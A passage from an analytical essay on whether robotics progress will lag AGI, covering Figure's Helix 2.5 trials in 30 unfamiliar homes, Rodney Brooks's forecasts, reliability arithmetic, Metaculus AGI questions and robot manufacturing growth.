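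Ai and colleagues report that the model can operate an espresso machine, peel vegetables and fold laundry without extra training for each task. It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, and did as well as expert human operators controlling the robot remotely. The comparison is useful but sets a low standard, because the operators were trying the task on that robot for the first time, and a person folding a shirt by hand would do much better.

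Figure ran a stricter test in September 2026. Its Helix 2.5 model controlled a humanoid in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It had learned these three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules:

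- To tidy a room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
- To fold a towel, it had to bring the four corners within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes.
- To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth, with a minute for each pillow and each side.
- An incomplete task earned no credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

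The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to the columnist Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical model without general training on human behaviour succeeded in 8.3% of attempts by his figures, or 9% according to Infobae. The general training used Index, Figure's collection of videos that people record with phones and wearable cameras. More than 86,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Index would take less than three weeks to gather as much video as V-JEPA 2 trained on.

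This is the best evidence against Brooks's view that video is the wrong data, because the video made a large difference even though it contains no touch data. But the tasks suit a robot with crude hands. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had explained a year earlier that towels are a favourite because a robot can fold one by pinching and pulling, with a precision of one to three centimetres, and can check its grip by sight. Holson proposed harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

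Less than two months before Figure's test, Brooks had written that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure used real homes, so his complaint needs revising. The test did not fulfil his prediction about a robot that can get around almost any home, because it did not require the robot to climb steps. Even if it had fulfilled the prediction, the timing would have been consistent with his forecast, which gave 2026 as the earliest year.

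### From a demonstration to dependable work

A 56% success rate would frustrate a household. If the robot had to finish ten chores a day and each had an independent 56% chance of success, it would complete all ten on about three days in a thousand. To complete all ten on 90% of days, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each chore.

Scoring only whole tasks can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys to clear a room, with the same chance of success on each. If it succeeds with 84% of toys, it will clear the room about 9% of the time. At 96%, it will clear the room about 56% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the actual figure combines three different tasks, but it shows how a moderate improvement at each step can multiply the final score by six.

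The robot was slow at some jobs. In Figure's video, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, retrying when it failed to grasp the last item, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Speed matters less if a robot can work through the night unsupervised.

All these results come from the developers. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody had independently peer-reviewed the Helix 2.5 figures. Outside tests of other models have been less favorable. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model on their own robot arm. Without extra training, the model succeeded at simple tasks roughly 20 to 50% of the time.

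Factories provide longer trials in easier conditions. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours in 2025. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW adapted the factory for the robot, adding safety barriers and improving 5G coverage, rather than simply putting it in a worker's place. The robot did useful work for months, but the totals don't include how often someone had to help it.

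Some companies plan for people to help their home robots. 1X advertises its NEO humanoid for $20,000 and promises basic autonomy, but owners can schedule an expert to supervise the robot remotely for difficult or unfamiliar chores.

Self-driving taxis show why it matters how often a robot needs human help. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests that replies came late, and stationary cars blocked some of the junctions. A robot that needs help once an hour may be useful to someone who owns one, but a company with a million would need a very large staff to help them.

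Brooks's "third law of robotics" is a rule of thumb that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and about ten more for each additional nine (99.99%, and so on). If Figure's test counts as the demonstration, its robot would reach 99.9% in about 2036 at the earliest. The rule generalises from past experience and is not a physical law.

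Brooks is more hopeful about machines with narrower jobs. In his conference slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), he calls the present a golden age for putting robots to work, because phones, scooters and household appliances have made cameras, motors and processors cheap. A robot that picks up parcels with a suction cup, for example, needs hardly any sense of touch, because the cup changes shape to fit the parcel. Machines like this could take over a lot of physical work without matching the human hand.

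Physical Intelligence also still expects customers to adapt its models. In October 2026, its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a service that lets other companies upload their data and train a model for their own robots. The company says good general models greatly reduce the data and effort needed for this, but it describes deploying robots as challenging.

### Two Metaculus questions

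Slow progress in robotics delays AGI only if AGI must do physical work. Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus allow a rough comparison. In both, forecasters predict when someone will publicly announce a single system that passes a set of tests, but only one of the two sets requires a robot. Both sets include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

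| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Forecasters | About 1,800 | About 1,900 |
| Conversation | A Turing test in text, of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to catch the machine out |
| Written tests | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and a score in the top quarter on a US college entrance test in mathematics | 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on a set of programming problems |
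| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical task | None | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

The medians are just over four years apart, but the robot's model car task does not account for the whole gap, because the second question also has a longer, harder Turing test and different written tests. The written tests probably add little, since leading models already do very well on tests of that kind. The Turing test could add more, because a developer has to build a system that imitates a person for two hours and then arrange a fair trial. Even if the model car task explained the whole gap, forecasters would be expecting robotics to catch up in about four years, much sooner than Brooks does.

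Yet Brooks and the forecasters could both be right. The car is a one-eighth scale model with many small parts, so building it requires fine handling that is hard for current robots. But the robot only has to succeed in a test, where it can stand on a bench behind a barrier, work slowly and use any suitable hands, and it doesn't have to be sold. A laboratory robot could pass the test in 2032 while the hands on robots in ordinary use remained poor until after 2036.

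Forecast dates depend more on who is forecasting and what standard they use than on whether the system must control a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median is 2050, about 18 years after the Metaculus median for a system that must build a model car, even though the institute's definition includes no physical work. That definition requires a system to outperform professionals in every desk occupation, which is far more demanding than passing the few tests in the Metaculus question.

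### Whether AI could speed up robotics

People who expect robots soon after AGI argue that an AI able to do research would work on robotics too. A participant in the Second Thoughts discussion called this argument handwaving, but Brooks's essay lends it some support. The obstacles he names are largely gaps in knowledge, such as how to record touch and what a robot should learn from it. He also thinks the technology companies would get closer to their goals if they spent a fifth as much and gave it all to university researchers. If robotics lacks good research, millions of hours of it from AI systems should help.

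Some of the work can be done without a robot. Figure used only simulation to train the part of Helix 02 that controls balance and movement, running more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, and then transferred it to real robots. If each environment ran at normal speed, one hour would provide about 23 years of practice. AI researchers could also find methods that learn more from existing recordings, as Ai and colleagues did by labelling failures.

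Simulation is less reliable for soft or slippery things, such as dough, cloth or a wet plate, because small errors in simulated friction or stiffness change the outcome. Developers must eventually test robots on real objects, and faster researchers can't make those objects move faster. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or about a day for ten robots. Showing that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without an injury, or four months for 1,000 robots working day and night. After a major change to the robot, developers would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

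Trials of this kind add months or a few years for a company with many robots, much less than the decades Brooks has in mind. He expects research and adoption to be slow, and working at scale to be far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks estimated that new ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, with hardware taking longer. He first heard a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco.

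When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake with every technology he described. This history is good evidence, but none of those technologies could do research, so we can't be sure from it that a technology that can do research would follow the same pattern. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, which suggests that software can spread much faster than Brooks allows when people already own the computers to run it.

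Robots do not have that advantage, because somebody has to make each one. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. At that rate, it would take about 48 years to reach 90 million a year, roughly the world's output of cars and lorries. It would take 16 years at the 38% annual growth that Falcon 9 achieved, and just over seven if installations doubled every year. Brooks also does not expect robot prices to fall as chip prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his reasoning that a robot must stay large enough to lift what people lift, so shrinking it might reduce the price by a factor of four at most.

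Better designs and cheaper factories could lower the price in other ways, and AI could help with both. But even if manufacturing takes decades, that delays the replacement of manual workers more than it delays AGI. A definition of AGI that includes physical skill requires a machine that can do the work, and the first few laboratory robots could meet that requirement.
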